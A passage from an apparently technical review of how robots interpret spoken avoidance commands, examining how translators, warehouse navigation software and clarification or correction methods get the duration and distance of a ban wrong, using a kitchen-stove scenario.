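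On the search-and-rescue sentences, 75.0 per cent of NL2TL's formulas accepted the good run and 79.4 per cent rejected the bad one, but only 54.4 per cent did both. About a fifth of the formulas accepted both runs, and a quarter rejected both. Linking a phrase to the wrong object can produce either result. If the software links "the stove" to an object that the robot never approaches, the robot can't break the ban, and the formula accepts both runs. If it links a place the robot should visit to the wrong object, the formula rejects both.

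Linking also affects duration. A translator can correctly give "Stay away until it's safe" the skeleton $\neg A\ \mathbf{W}\ B$ but link "safe" to *off* instead of *cool*, which ends the ban at 18:40 instead of 19:10.

### How a ban gets the wrong duration

A translator can change the duration of a ban by turning "until" into "always", losing a condition such as "while it's hot", or attaching the ban to the wrong part of the sentence. A condition can also disappear before the translation starts. In an example from English and colleagues, a GPT model had to copy a sentence with placeholders in place of the phrases, but it dropped the word "eventually", probably because the result sounded more natural. Dropping "tonight" in the same way would turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. GraFT avoids this kind of loss by labelling the words instead of rewriting the sentence.

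Liu and colleagues sorted the errors of their skeleton translator into five types: invalid formulas, the wrong pattern, the wrong number of places, places in the wrong positions, and valid formulas that fit no known pattern. The last type was the most common. Reading "until" as "always" would count as the wrong pattern, and attaching the ban to the wrong place would usually count as a wrong position. These types don't separate bans that last too long from bans that end too early, although these errors have very different consequences beside a hot stove.

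The trained models did well on most patterns when only the wording was new. When the researchers held back a whole pattern during training, only the prompted GPT models got a meaningful share right, mainly on short formulas or ones that shared parts with familiar patterns. The ETH Zurich researchers found something similar when they trained their second version only on a small set of sentences. It got 44 per cent of the unfamiliar shapes right, and in one training run 96 per cent of its errors had the wrong arrangement of operators. That arrangement determines when a ban applies, so these could well include the errors that matter most to the cook.

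The English word "until" does not always translate to the "until" operator. One older dataset contains the sentence "enter the blue or red room and proceed until the green room". Its reference formula uses two nested "eventually" operators and no "until", because the green room is the next destination.

People write the reference formulas or the templates behind them, and people misread LTL too. Greenman and colleagues began their research after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. Several of the errors they found would change the length of a ban:

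- **An extra "always".** Some students wrote formulas of the form $(\mathbf{G}\,p)\ \mathbf{U}\ q$. The kitchen version is $(\mathbf{G}\,\neg near)\ \mathbf{U}\ off$. If the stove is on when the ban starts, this formula forbids the robot from *ever* going near it, because "always" also covers the time after the stove goes off.
- **An "until" that forces a change.** Some people think that $p\ \mathbf{U}\ q$ requires $p$ to become false once $q$ is true. On that reading, $\neg near\ \mathbf{U}\ off$ would oblige the robot to drive to the stove as soon as somebody turns it off. This mistake appeared in 15 answers from the 57 students, 5 answers from a later group of 11, and 1 answer from the researchers.
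- **An "eventually" that means the first time.** Four answers from researchers suggested this reading. One of them expressed "exactly once" as $\mathbf{F}(p \land \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg p)$. With *near* as $p$, that formula allows any number of visits to the stove, as long as the robot stays away after the last one.

Any run in which the light is off at the first step satisfies $(\mathbf{G}\,Red)\ \mathbf{U}\ (\neg Red)$, an example of the first error, because "until" requires nothing of its first part if the second is already true. Greenman and colleagues mistakenly describe the formula as impossible to satisfy. If specialists can make this mistake in a paper about such mistakes, reference formulas probably contain some too. VLTL-Bench fills 43 templates with different objects, so a mistake in one template could affect about 170 sentences in each setting.

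Even careful annotators can choose different formulas for the same sentence. For "avoid A until B", Liu and colleagues use the weak "until", while the ETH Zurich catalogue uses the strong one, so a translation that is correct on one test would be wrong on the other.

### When the sentence has no duration

The sentences in these tests usually include their own time limits, so the tests measure whether software preserves a duration that is already stated. Lang2LTL's data includes "avoid visiting IES Test Prep school, till you observe bookstore on Elizabeth Street", the safety chip's room constraints use "before", and a warehouse sentence in VLTL-Bench begins "At every moment". A translator with 97 per cent accuracy on such sentences won't necessarily get the duration right about 97 per cent of the time for "stay away from the stove", which states no time limit.

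Data cleaning may make this worse. For VLTL-Bench, GPT-4o removed sentences it judged nonsensical or incorrect. The ETH Zurich researchers had a language model paraphrase some of their training sentences and kept a paraphrase only if the model could translate it back into an equivalent formula, which removed 292 of 7,780. Such checks help avoid training a translator on nonsense, but a sentence that doesn't specify a duration is also more likely to fail them.

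Some test commands lack a time limit. Lang2LTL's robot received "go to the stairs then the front desk, in addition avoid purple elevator", and the researchers recorded a success. The pattern for such commands is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg p$, so the robot had to avoid the elevator for the whole run. The fixed-question method also has a single template for a plain "avoid", which it treats as "never". In both cases, the designers chose the duration before anyone gave a command, and the score measures only whether the software applied their choice.

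Suppose ten cooks tell a robot to "stay away from the stove", and seven mean "while I'm cooking" while three mean "always". If every reference translation is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$ ("never be near the stove"), a translator that always produces this formula would score 100 per cent but match what only three of the cooks meant.

The chosen duration can also determine whether the robot can carry out a command. Lang2LTL's robot correctly refused "find the kitchen counter, in addition avoid the doorway", presumably because the only route to the counter led through the doorway. If the speaker had meant "avoid the doorway while the paint dries", the robot should have waited and then gone through.

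One search-and-rescue sentence in VLTL-Bench ends by saying that "stay away from the active gas leak holds in the step after that". The reference formula represents staying away as a single symbol, *avoid(active_gas_leak)*, that has to be true at one step. A translator can therefore get full marks without any operator that keeps the robot away from the leak afterwards, although in a real gas leak the robot would need to stay away for more than one step. VLTL-Bench includes "avoid" as an action to test whether software can tell it apart from the usual "always not".

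The best reply is that a translator should preserve what the sentence contains and shouldn't have to guess the duration. A household rule, or a system like ClarifySTL that asks the speaker, can supply it first. Once the command has become "stay away from the stove until it's cool", it resembles the test sentences, and the high scores apply. For a short errand, translating the command as "never" may also be close enough, because the ban often ends with the task.

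This reply is a good defence of the translators, but only if the software detects that the duration is missing. GraFT and the fixed-question method return a formula for every sentence, including one with a bare "avoid". A conformal translator can request help, but it does so only when its translation is uncertain. If the reference formula for every similar sentence in its calibration set was $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$, it would assign high confidence to that formula for "stay away from the stove" and would not ask how long the cook meant.

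## When a restriction takes effect, lapses or is lost in a running robot

A permanent ban, written as $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$, ends as soon as the program deletes the formula. To end the ten-minute ban $\mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\,\neg near$ on time, the program has to record when the ten minutes began. If it restarts the count whenever it computes a new path, the ban may never end. How long a restriction lasts can therefore differ from the duration in the formula, and often depends on an engineer's choices about memory, queues or cameras.

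### Four lifetimes in a warehouse

Chae and colleagues designed their warehouse interface to Nav2 partly to manage lifetimes. After a language model on a local computer has filled in the form for an instruction, a fixed program checks it. If the form passes, the program makes it the current mission and gives the closed zones the same cost as an obstacle. The interface distinguishes four kinds of ban:

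| Kind of ban | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-scoped | "avoid Zone A" | the next accepted mission that doesn't repeat it |
| Timed | "avoid Zone A for thirty minutes" | a timer |
| Permanent | a zone that is always closed | neither a timer nor a new mission |
| Event-dependent | closed, except during a fire alarm | the event, if its rule has a higher priority |

The paper lists no field for "permanent", so it is unclear how an operator would ask for a permanent ban in words.

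The program stores mission-scoped bans in the same record as the destination. Let $m$ be that record, $r$ a separate record of timed and permanent bans, $e$ the current events and $u$ the new form. The next mission is

$$m^{+} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u \text{ passes the checks against } r \text{ and } e, \\ m & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The new form completely replaces the old one, but the bans in $r$ continue. If the new mission has to pass through a zone that a timed ban has closed, the program rejects the mission instead of silently dropping the ban.

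Adding "for an hour" to a command therefore sets an end time and also moves the ban into the record that survives the next mission. Without a duration, "Avoid Zone A" can be lost a minute later, when the operator sends the robot somewhere else. This ban is the most easily lost of the four, even though catalogues of temporal logic translate a command with no end time as "always".

This rule has advantages in a warehouse, where each instruction describes a whole mission, an operator can read all its ordinary bans in one place, and old bans don't pile up. But other designers have chosen the opposite. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a phone assistant whose user asked for alarms on weekdays only, changed the subject for four turns and then requested alarms at two times. The assistant applied the weekday rule to both. That is one published example, but most cooks would probably expect the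 robot to work the same way. After telling it about the stove once, they would assume the ban was understood and find it odd to repeat it with every order.

### Limits on the numbers

A duration must be positive and no longer than 1,440 minutes (one day). For a clock interval, the only stated requirement is that the end comes after the start. If a duration is too long, the program rejects the whole form rather than shortening the duration. For example, if the language model writes "keep out of Zone A for two days" as 2,880 minutes, the zone stays open unless the operator notices the rejection and rephrases. But the limit also stops a misread number from closing an aisle for months.

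The permitted radius around people and forklifts runs from 0.1 to 10 m, which hardly narrows the choice. Some of the test commands ask the robot to avoid people without giving a radius, and the expected form then contains a default. The paper gives neither the default's value nor a reason for it. However, its list of errors includes a model adding an unrequested rule to keep 1.5 m away from people, and the model may well have copied that distance from the default in its instructions. If so, the default is at the top of the range that laboratory studies support.

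This system can't give a stove a radius, so somebody would have to set the distance beforehand by drawing a stove zone on the map. The cook couldn't say "until it's cool" because the only events are a fire alarm and a low battery, though an engineer could add one for a cool stove. The fire-alarm rule would also need rethinking, because opening a closed passage during a fire is sensible in a warehouse, but in a kitchen the stove may be what is on fire.

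### When the ban starts

The four language models that Chae and colleagues tested took 1.7 to 3.0 seconds on average to fill in the form. A kitchen robot moving at 0.3 m/s covers 0.5 to 0.9 m in that time, enough to get from the end of the counter to the oven door.

A longer delay can occur when instructions arrive during a mission, because they wait in a queue and the program checks each one again before it takes effect. If the robot is already cleaning when the cook says "stay away from the stove", a queued ban would start only after the cleaning was over, too late to be useful. The paper also mentions replacements that cancel the current goal, so some instructions can apparently skip the queue.

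The interface applies an active ban to the map that the route planner uses, but not to the smaller map that the controller uses to steer around nearby obstacles. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up therefore doesn't impose the bans on the controller as hard constraints. A robot that swerves around a chair could presumably cut through the corner of a closed zone.

### The 150-command test

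The researchers tested the interface on 150 English commands, built from ten kinds of request in five styles of wording. The styles ranged from direct orders to indirect hints and sentences in which the speaker makes a correction. The expected forms covered zones, destinations, costs, radii, durations and event rules, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected form in full.

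| | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 23 |
| Keyword program, no language model | 44 | 101 | 5 |

All four models are small enough for a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, so larger ones might do better. But the researchers, who knew which fields the form had, wrote the commands with help from AI. They also wrote the expected answers, the instructions to the models and the keyword program. Someone who has never seen the form could easily ask for a ban "until the floor's dry", which the form has no field for.

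The language models produced 40 wrong forms that the checking program accepted. In 25 of them, the model had added a ban or a required passage that nobody requested, and in 6 it had left out a requested ban on a zone or on approaching people. Missing bans are rarer but more serious, because nothing in the planner's map then keeps the robot out. In one of its three errors, Qwen3.5-9B dropped the ban on Zone C but correctly kept the rest of a long instruction, including a passage through Zone B and a 2 m radius around people. A form without the ban is still valid, so the checking program couldn't detect the omission, and the ban was lost before it took effect.

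In another error, the instruction set a cost of 40 for crossing a zone, but the form closed the zone for 40 minutes, accidentally giving the restriction a lifetime. The error also passes the checks, because 40 is an acceptable number of minutes.

In its own tests, the program that manages the lifetimes rejected all 37 faulty forms and kept the previous mission each time. With stand-ins for the language model and the robot, it dropped unmentioned bans when a new mission arrived, rejected a request to route the robot through a zone under a timed ban, and accepted the same request after the ban had expired. These results are good evidence that the software follows its lifetime rules, but they don't show whether operators would expect those rules.

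For the driving trials, the researchers supplied correct forms, so no misread command could affect the results. In one simulated task, a robot whose form listed a corridor closure finished in 86 seconds. Without that information, it drove up to the blockage first and took 114 seconds. Over three tasks, mean times fell by 18 to 25 per cent in simulation and by 23 to 35 per cent with a real robot. Most of this reduction comes from knowing about a closure in advance. In a separate simulation run, a timed ban expired while the robot was on its way, and the planner switched to a route through the reopened zone.

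### Durations that nobody chose

In most other systems, no field or rule sets the lifetime, and it results from how the software stores its instructions.

Feng and colleagues, whose safety filter enforces bans from a form with no time field, keep a list of active instructions capped at $M$ entries. The paper gives no value for $M$ and doesn't specify which entry is removed when the list is full. If the software drops the oldest, a ban lasts until $M$ more instructions have arrived. With $M = 10$, that is ten weeks in a household that gives one instruction a week, but it could be under an hour on an evening when the cook gives a dozen. If the software refuses new entries instead, the eleventh instruction never takes effect. Both outcomes are inferences from the cap, and the experiments couldn't have shown either because each trial ended after 35 seconds.

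*NORM-Nav* merges long-term rules such as "avoid entering the grass", which are valid for the whole task, with short-term ones such as "pass through the curtain". The merged entries don't record which kind of rule they came from, so a cook's "not now" and "never" would presumably become the same entry and last as long as the merged list does.

Huang and colleagues' VoxPoser divides an instruction for a robot arm into sub-tasks. "Put the pan in the sink and keep away from the stove" might become "grasp the pan", "move to the sink" and "let go". The language model writes new code for each sub-task, and every new avoidance map starts at zero, so the ban continues only if the model includes it again. If the model did so in 95 per cent of sub-tasks, independently each time, it would include the ban in all ten sub-tasks of a ten-part task only about 60 per cent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).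 The real rate is unknown. Each simulated test had a single phase, so none tested whether a ban continues from one sub-task to the next.

**An expired detection.** In the warehouse interface, the zone around a person lasts only as long as the software keeps the camera's detection of that person. If the cook crouches behind a counter or the robot turns its camera away, the zone eventually disappears, even though the instruction is still in force. The paper doesn't specify how long this takes. But if detections never expired, a person who crossed the room would leave forbidden circles all along their path.

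*NORM-Nav* has a similar limit for all objects, because it builds each object's outline from only the most recent camera frames. A stove that has been out of view for long enough would lose its outline, and the ban would no longer cover any floor. Feng and colleagues' software instead builds a lasting three-dimensional model of each object, so the ban should continue when the object is out of view.

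Asia Research News' *Robots That Spread and Forget Like Humans* describes a system from the laboratory behind the warehouse interface, in which robots share information about obstacles and gradually forget it. In a simulated logistics centre, this cut driving time by up to 30.1 per cent compared with ordinary navigation. Forgetting works for obstacles because a laser scanner will detect a forgotten pallet again if it is still there. No sensor can detect a forgotten ban, so software that forgets bans in the same way will lose them permanently.

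Some robots keep no separate list of restrictions, so a ban exists only as a sentence in a language model's conversation. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) concerns robot arms whose language model works through a task in hundreds of steps. By the time the arm gets close to the obstacle, the instruction to avoid it is tens of thousands of words and word fragments back in the conversation, and language models follow such early instructions less reliably. The paper's system therefore defines a box around the obstacle, stores it outside the conversation, and checks each route against it before the arm moves.

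However, bans may be lost less often than other instructions. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested rules for written answers and found that models almost never broke bans such as "never use a comma" but often left out a required closing phrase. According to the paper, this is because a ban applies to every new word, while the closing phrase matters only once, at the end. A ban on going near the stove could be more like the closing phrase, because a robot that spends forty minutes in the bedrooms has no occasion to apply it until it enters the kitchen.

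### From 18:00 to the night-time clean

Suppose the robot is in its dock at 18:00 when the cook says "keep away from the stove". At 18:20 the cook says "clean the floor". Without a ban, the robot would reach the strip in front of the stove at 18:35. As before, the stove is on until 18:40 and cool by 19:10. The robot also cleans the kitchen every night at 02:00. The table applies each lifetime rule to this scenario. Its entries are inferences from the designs, since nobody has run the test.

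| Lifetime rule | When the ban ends | At the hot stove at 18:35? | Strip cleaned at 02:00? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new mission drops it | 18:20 | yes | yes |
| Timer set to 30 minutes | 18:30 | yes | yes |
| Timer set to 90 minutes | 19:30 | no | yes |
| Event: the stove is cool | 19:10 | no | yes |
| Permanent | when somebody removes it | no | no |
| Capped list, oldest entry dropped | when enough new instructions arrive | no | no, unless the list has overflowed |
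| New map for each sub-task | 18:20, unless the model repeats the ban | yes, unless repeated | yes, unless repeated |
| Active only while the camera detects the stove | on and off all evening | only if the camera misses the stove | only if the camera misses the stove |

The first row is the rule for ordinary bans in the warehouse interface. The robot stood in its dock from 18:00 to 18:20, so under this rule the ban lapsed without ever changing a path. Nothing would alert the cook, because the program accepts "clean the floor" as a valid mission.

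The 90-minute timer gives the right result this evening and would still work if dinner ran twenty minutes late. But somebody has to choose the 90 minutes, because "keep away from the stove" doesn't specify a duration. The event rule works for a dinner of any length if the robot can measure the stove's temperature.

*NORM-Nav* would match the first row if its software builds a new set of rules for each task, and the permanent ban if it keeps the old set. With the camera rule, the robot might clean the strip at night by accident, because it may not recognize the stove in a dark kitchen.

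Nav2's built-in keep-out zones also impose a permanent ban. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains that the software reads these zones from an image file called the mask. The zones stay closed until someone supplies a different mask, and a cook is unlikely to do that after dinner.

### Too short or too long

One early lapse beside a hot stove is worse than one night with a greasy floor, but a ban that never ends leaves the floor greasy every night until somebody notices. Let $p$ be the chance that an early lapse causes an accident, $H$ the harm of the accident, $g$ the nuisance of one night with a greasy strip, and $N$ the number of nights before somebody lifts the permanent ban. The permanent ban is the worse of the two if

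$$N g > p H, \quad \text{that is,} \quad N > \frac{pH}{g}.$$

Suppose one lapse in 500 ends in a scald, and the household would put up with 10,000 greasy nights, or about 27 years, to avoid a scald. The permanent ban is better only if somebody lifts it within 20 nights. If the only harm is that the robot annoys the cook, every lapse causes it, so $p = 1$. If that annoyance is as bad as two greasy nights, the ban is better only if somebody lifts it within 2 nights. These figures are invented, but they show that even for a stove, a permanent ban isn't automatically the cautious choice.

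Permanent bans can also do harm that the formula leaves out. In Chae and colleagues' trial with a real robot, a closed passage lengthened the route from 5.2 m to 9.3 m, and a fire-alarm rule was needed to open the passage. In a capped list that drops the oldest entry, outdated bans take up places, so an important ban can be dropped too early.

Training a language model to remember active rules can make it more likely to apply withdrawn ones. *StateWise* (2026) studied text conversations in which the user adds and withdraws rules such as "no commas" or "no digits". Untrained models followed the active rules less reliably as the conversation went on, and kept applying withdrawn rules at a steady rate of 0.09 to 0.13 per turn. Small models trained to track which rules were active learned to do so almost perfectly. However, every version of one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, that was trained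 on worked examples applied withdrawn rules about twice as often as before training. A further stage of training removed most of these errors without changing how well the model tracked the rules.

If robots behave similarly, a correct list of active bans doesn't prove that the robot has stopped obeying the old ones. To check, somebody has to tell it "you can go back to the stove now" and watch where it drives. The problem is much smaller when the ban is a set of cells in a cost map. Chae and colleagues closed and reopened a zone and found that all the costs in and around it had returned to their original values, including the raised costs along its edge.

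## Finding out what extent a person intended

A simple experiment could show how often a robot gets the extent wrong. A cook says "stay away from the stove", the software colours the forbidden floor on a plan of the kitchen and adds an end time, and the cook adjusts the edge and the time until both are right. The corrections would measure, in centimetres and minutes, how far the chosen extent was from the intended one. No published study seems to have done this for avoidance commands. A few studies compare people and models on related questions, and several methods let a person correct a robot's choice.

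### How closely models agree with people

In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) filmed a cup taking five routes through each of two scenes, a kitchen and a set of shelves, to compare judgments of risk. Seventeen people ranked the routes by risk. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 then picked the safest and the riskiest route, several times each.

| | Agreed with people, kitchen | Agreed with people, shelves |
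|---|---|---|
| Versions that reason before answering | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Faster versions | 4 of 12 | 6 of 16 |

A random pick would agree one time in five, so the slower versions did little better than chance on the shelves. The comparison is a bit unfair to the models, because they received only the first and last picture of each route while the people watched the whole video. It also covers only two scenes. Even perfect agreement wouldn't determine the margin, since a person and a model can agree that the laptop is the riskiest thing to carry a cup past and still differ by 30 cm on how far away to stay.

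There is little evidence on how models handle words for distance. *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested vision-language models on words such as "this" and "that", which people choose partly by how far away an object is. None of the models reproduced the human pattern, and some hardly adjusted their choice to the distance. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, is very small, so the strongest current models may do better.

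There is even less research on time. *TRAVELER* (2025) tests language models on vague expressions such as "recently" and "some time ago", using a survey in which native speakers rated how well each expression fitted an event that happened a given time ago. Those expressions describe past events, whereas a cook who says "stay away for a while" is talking about the next hour. Nobody seems to have measured how long people expect such a command to last.

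### Five ways to get the extent wrong

A distance can be right for a robot in one posture and too small in another. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if their humanoid robot stretched out its arms but the planner kept using 0.88 m, the limit for lowered arms. At 1.10 m, about 36 per cent of people would already have stopped the robot, instead of the intended 20 per cent.

The experiment measured distance from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person's chair, so part of the extra room people wanted is the length of the robot's arms. The experiment can't show whether people were watching the robot's hands or its body. Either way, a planner that measures from the centre has the wrong distance.

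A distance can also be too large. In a pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a delivery robot in a corridor while a hidden operator controlled it. They liked the robot to move aside, but felt it came uncomfortably close when it started doing so 6 m away. When it started at 10 m, some found its behaviour confusing. The designers chose 8 m.

The table sorts the known gaps. The right-hand column comes from tests or designs in which nobody asked a speaker what they had meant.

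| Gap | Closest measurement with people | Example from software |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | 36% instead of 20% would stop a humanoid with outstretched arms | with too few sample points, a planner drove through a fireplace's hot zone |
| Too large | some people found a 10 m reaction distance confusing | "avoid the exercise station" closed off four times the true area |
| Measured from the wrong point | outstretched arms add 31 to 36 cm to the stopping distance | a filter checks the gripper but not the cup it holds |
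| Ended too early | none | the next warehouse mission drops a ban with no stated duration |
| Never ended | none | a keep-out zone stays until somebody replaces the map file |

The evidence on distance is indirect, and the evidence on duration comes only from how the software works. The gap on duration is serious because, beside a hot oven, a ban that ends ten minutes early is probably worse than one that is ten centimetres too narrow.

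### Asking before the robot moves

The most direct way to learn the intended distance or duration is to ask the user. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that questions the user before it translates a requirement into signal temporal logic.

1. A language model trained on labelled examples decides whether the requirement lacks a time, a number or a condition.
2. If it does, GPT-4o writes a question about the missing part only.
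3. The user answers, GPT-4o rewrites the requirement, and the first model checks it again.
4. Once nothing is missing, another model looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, the software generates several formulas for the same sentence, translates them back into English, and asks the user about the differences.
5. A further model writes the final formula.

Given "stay away from the stove", the system would presumably ask how far and for how long. Much of the task is noticing that a command is missing information. The detector trained to do this was right about 91 per cent of the time on a test set made for the purpose, while general models given only instructions and a few examples scored between 51 and 68 per cent. Three computer science students with some training scored 79 per cent. The general models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are much weaker than today's, so the gap may have shrunk.

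When a requirement lacked a time, the finished formula was correct in 91.5 per cent of cases on one dataset and 92.8 per cent on another. The best general model that followed the same question-and-answer procedure reached 74.8 and 69.8 per cent, so asking well-aimed questions helps.

But the ten people who answered the questions all had at least three years of experience with signal temporal logic and hadn't written the requirements themselves, so their answers can't show what a speaker intended. Formulas based on different people's answers to the same requirement matched 87.2 per cent of the time. That is surprisingly high if the answers were open, because people making up a missing duration would rarely pick the same number. The materials probably left them little to decide, which made their task easier than that of a cook who has to choose between half an hour and "until I say so".

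The paper's worked example also shows how software can lose a correct answer. One signal, $x_2$, has to decrease for 30 seconds if another, $x_1$, exceeds 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds. The software asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says the first time $x_1$ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5).$$

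The "always" part counts time from the start of the run. If $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2 after 60 seconds, the formula checks $x_2$ from 0 to 30 seconds instead of from 60 to 90. Even if the cook answered the question correctly, "once the stove is on, keep away for half an hour" would become a ban on the first half hour after the command, when the stove might still be cold.

### Showing the path, or letting people draw the line

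The other approach lets the person react to a proposal. In *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the robot already has a path, and a language model writes code that changes it to follow an instruction. The software draws the old path in blue and the new one in red. A second language model explains the code in plain language, including what its main numbers do. The user can then correct the result and choose whether the correction applies to the original path or the changed one.

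One of their examples of an ambiguous command is "Stay at a larger distance from the cup". It could call for a small change near the cup or a shift of the whole path, and a picture quickly settles which. A picture can also reveal a bad rule. For "move closer to the cassette", the printed code moves every point of the path 10 per cent of the way towards the object. Suppose a model reversed that rule to keep a robot further from the stove. A point 0.5 m from the stove would move by only 5 cm, while a point 3 m away would move by 30 cm, so the rule would mostly change the part of the path that was already far from the stove. This is much easier to see in a drawing than in the line `factor = 0.1`.

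Thirty people, half of them robotics experts, took part in the evaluation. One person corrected a path until satisfied, and a different person then rated how well it matched the instruction. Across 690 evaluations, 81.4 per cent of the paths got a 4 or 5 out of 5. Feedback raised the success rate with all three language models. People rated the explanations 4.1 out of 5 on average.

Using a second rater prevents people from grading their own work generously, but it also means that the person who made the corrections doesn't judge the result. The rater can check that the robot stays further from the cup than before, but 10 cm more and 50 cm more both match the instruction. The instructions also came from a dataset, so nobody in the study was trying to protect their own cup.

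A description in words is easier to approve by mistake. In *Trajectory Adaptation Using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Ghosh and Prakash (2025) show the user a step-by-step plan before the code runs. One of their example commands is to walk "at a distance of at least 10 from the fan", with no unit. A plan that repeated "at least 10" would look right whether the user meant 10 cm or 10 m. They report no user study, and they warn that people interpret words such as "very" differently.

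A drawn path also doesn't show how long the ban lasts. This evening's path looks the same whether the ban ends when the stove is cool or never ends. A household would need a second display for the duration, perhaps just a line such as "until 19:10" with a button to change it.

People can also draw the forbidden region themselves. Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017), in *Virtual Borders*, gave 15 non-experts a tablet that overlays a border on the camera image of a room. They drew borders as accurately as they did with visual markers or a laser pointer, and much faster. In *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (2019), the tasks included closing off a room for privacy and keeping a robot off a 2 by 1.25 m carpet. Drawing works very well for a carpet because people can trace its edge. The floor in front of a stove has no such edge, so the cook has to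 decide where the line goes, but doesn't have to specify a distance in numbers.

### Corrections in words and by hand

Many people will correct a robot only once they see it doing something wrong. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) turns spoken corrections into changes to a planner's cost function by adding constraints or intermediate goals. On tasks where the original planner had failed, the robot succeeded 81 per cent of the time with one correction and 93 per cent with two. These figures measure whether the robot completed the task, which is a much easier question than whether it kept the right distance.

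Corrections tend to be relative. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), people told a robot arm things like "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". Unlike a number, a relative correction from someone watching the robot can compensate for errors in the robot's measurements. When the arm misjudged depth and let go of an object too high above a surface, a person could see the mistake at once, although it was hard to detect in the camera images. Likewise, someone who says "further from the stove" while watching the robot is judging the real distance rather than the robot's estimate of it.

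A push is more exact than a sentence but harder to interpret. Suppose the robot is driving along the aisle and the cook nudges it away from the stove with a foot, which also moves it closer to the counter. A program that learns only from the push can't determine which of these changes the cook wanted.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine both signals. The robot scores paths by features, such as distance from the stove, each with a weight. A language model reads what the person said and decides which features it concerns, how far their weights should move, and how certain it is. The paper's assumptions then give the most probable change in one weight as

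$$\Delta\theta = \frac{p + \mu/\sigma_L^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_L^2},$$

where $p$ is how much the push changed the feature, $\mu$ the change suggested by the words, $\sigma_L^2$ the uncertainty of that suggestion, and $\sigma_0^2$ how freely the weight may move. The last of these is large for features the person mentioned and tiny for the others.

Suppose the nudge raises the stove feature by 0.2 and lowers the counter feature by 0.2. Without words, and with $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, both weights change by 0.2, so the robot also learns to seek the counter. If the cook adds "away from the stove", with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma_L^2 = 1$, the stove's weight rises by 0.6. The words suggest no value for the counter's weight, which changes by only 0.002 with $\sigma_0^2 = 0.01$. A bare "stay away!" would give a less certain suggestion, so the nudge would count for more.

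In simulated driving and a robot-arm task, this cut the error in the learned weights by more than 70 per cent compared with both learning from pushes alone and a simpler way of combining the two. In two user studies, people found the system easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned.

However, the robot learns a weight rather than a distance in metres, so its distance from the stove still varies with the route. The method also assumes that preferences stay the same throughout an episode, so if the stove cools halfway through, the robot keeps avoiding it just as strongly until somebody corrects it again. A correction by foot comes only after the robot has got too close, which is acceptable when the robot is merely a nuisance but may be too late to prevent an accident with a pan of boiling water.

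### Adapting to the person

A robot could also set its distance from what it knows about the user. Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues, in *GPTAlly*, do this for an arm that shares a table with a person. The user says something like "I am not confident with robots, please be careful", and GPT-4 turns it into a factor $g$ between 0 and 2. In simplified form, the danger score is

$$D = S(g \cdot f),$$

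where $f$ combines the arm's speed with its distance from the nearest part of the person's body, and $S$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The arm stops when $D$ exceeds 0.8, so nobody enters a stopping distance. It follows from the factor.

The stopping distance depends on the user's factor $g$. Suppose $f$ falls evenly from 2 at contact to 0 at 80 cm, and the arm stops once $g \cdot f$ reaches 1. The arm then stops 40 cm from a neutral user with $g = 1$ and 53 cm from a nervous one with $g = 1.5$. With $g = 0.5$, it doesn't stop until it touches the person. At $g = 0$, the score doesn't depend on distance or speed. The designers added separate checks on where the arm may go, but it would still be safer to keep confident users' factors well above zero.

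GPT-4 and 32 people chose a factor for each of 12 statements. Their answers followed a similar trend, and GPT-4 even raised the factor for a heartbroken user. This is decent evidence that a model can rank statements by nervousness. However, the participants were choosing a position on a scale, and they did so in online forms rather than sitting across from the arm.

Participants also watched how the arm behaved with factors of 0.5 and 1.5 and rated their satisfaction. The paper concludes that at least 75 per cent of the ratings were above neutral because the 75th percentile was above neutral. That shows only that at least about a quarter of the ratings were, so we don't know whether most people liked the adjusted behaviour.

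A cook's confidence around robots is a poor guide to what they mean by "stay away". Someone who has lived with robots for years and isn't afraid of them may still want a robot to keep well away from the stove because there is oil on the floor.

Chen and colleagues learn distances from what people do. In seven short videos, one person carried objects around other objects, for instance a cup around a stove, and was asked to do so safely. From the distances in the videos, a neural network learns to estimate $g(d)$, here the share of safe distances below $d$. ChatGPT separately rates how safe the pair of objects is, as a number $h$ from 0 to 1. The software multiplies the two and sets the margin where

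$$g(d)\,h = 0.1.$$

If $h = 1$, the margin is the distance that the person stayed beyond 90 per cent of the time. If $h = 0.5$, it is the distance they stayed beyond 80 per cent of the time, which is larger because $g$ rises with distance by definition. If $h = 0$, no distance would be enough, so the researchers let $h$ rise slowly as the objects move apart. With their settings, even the most dangerous pair can get a finite margin, though never one below about 21 cm.

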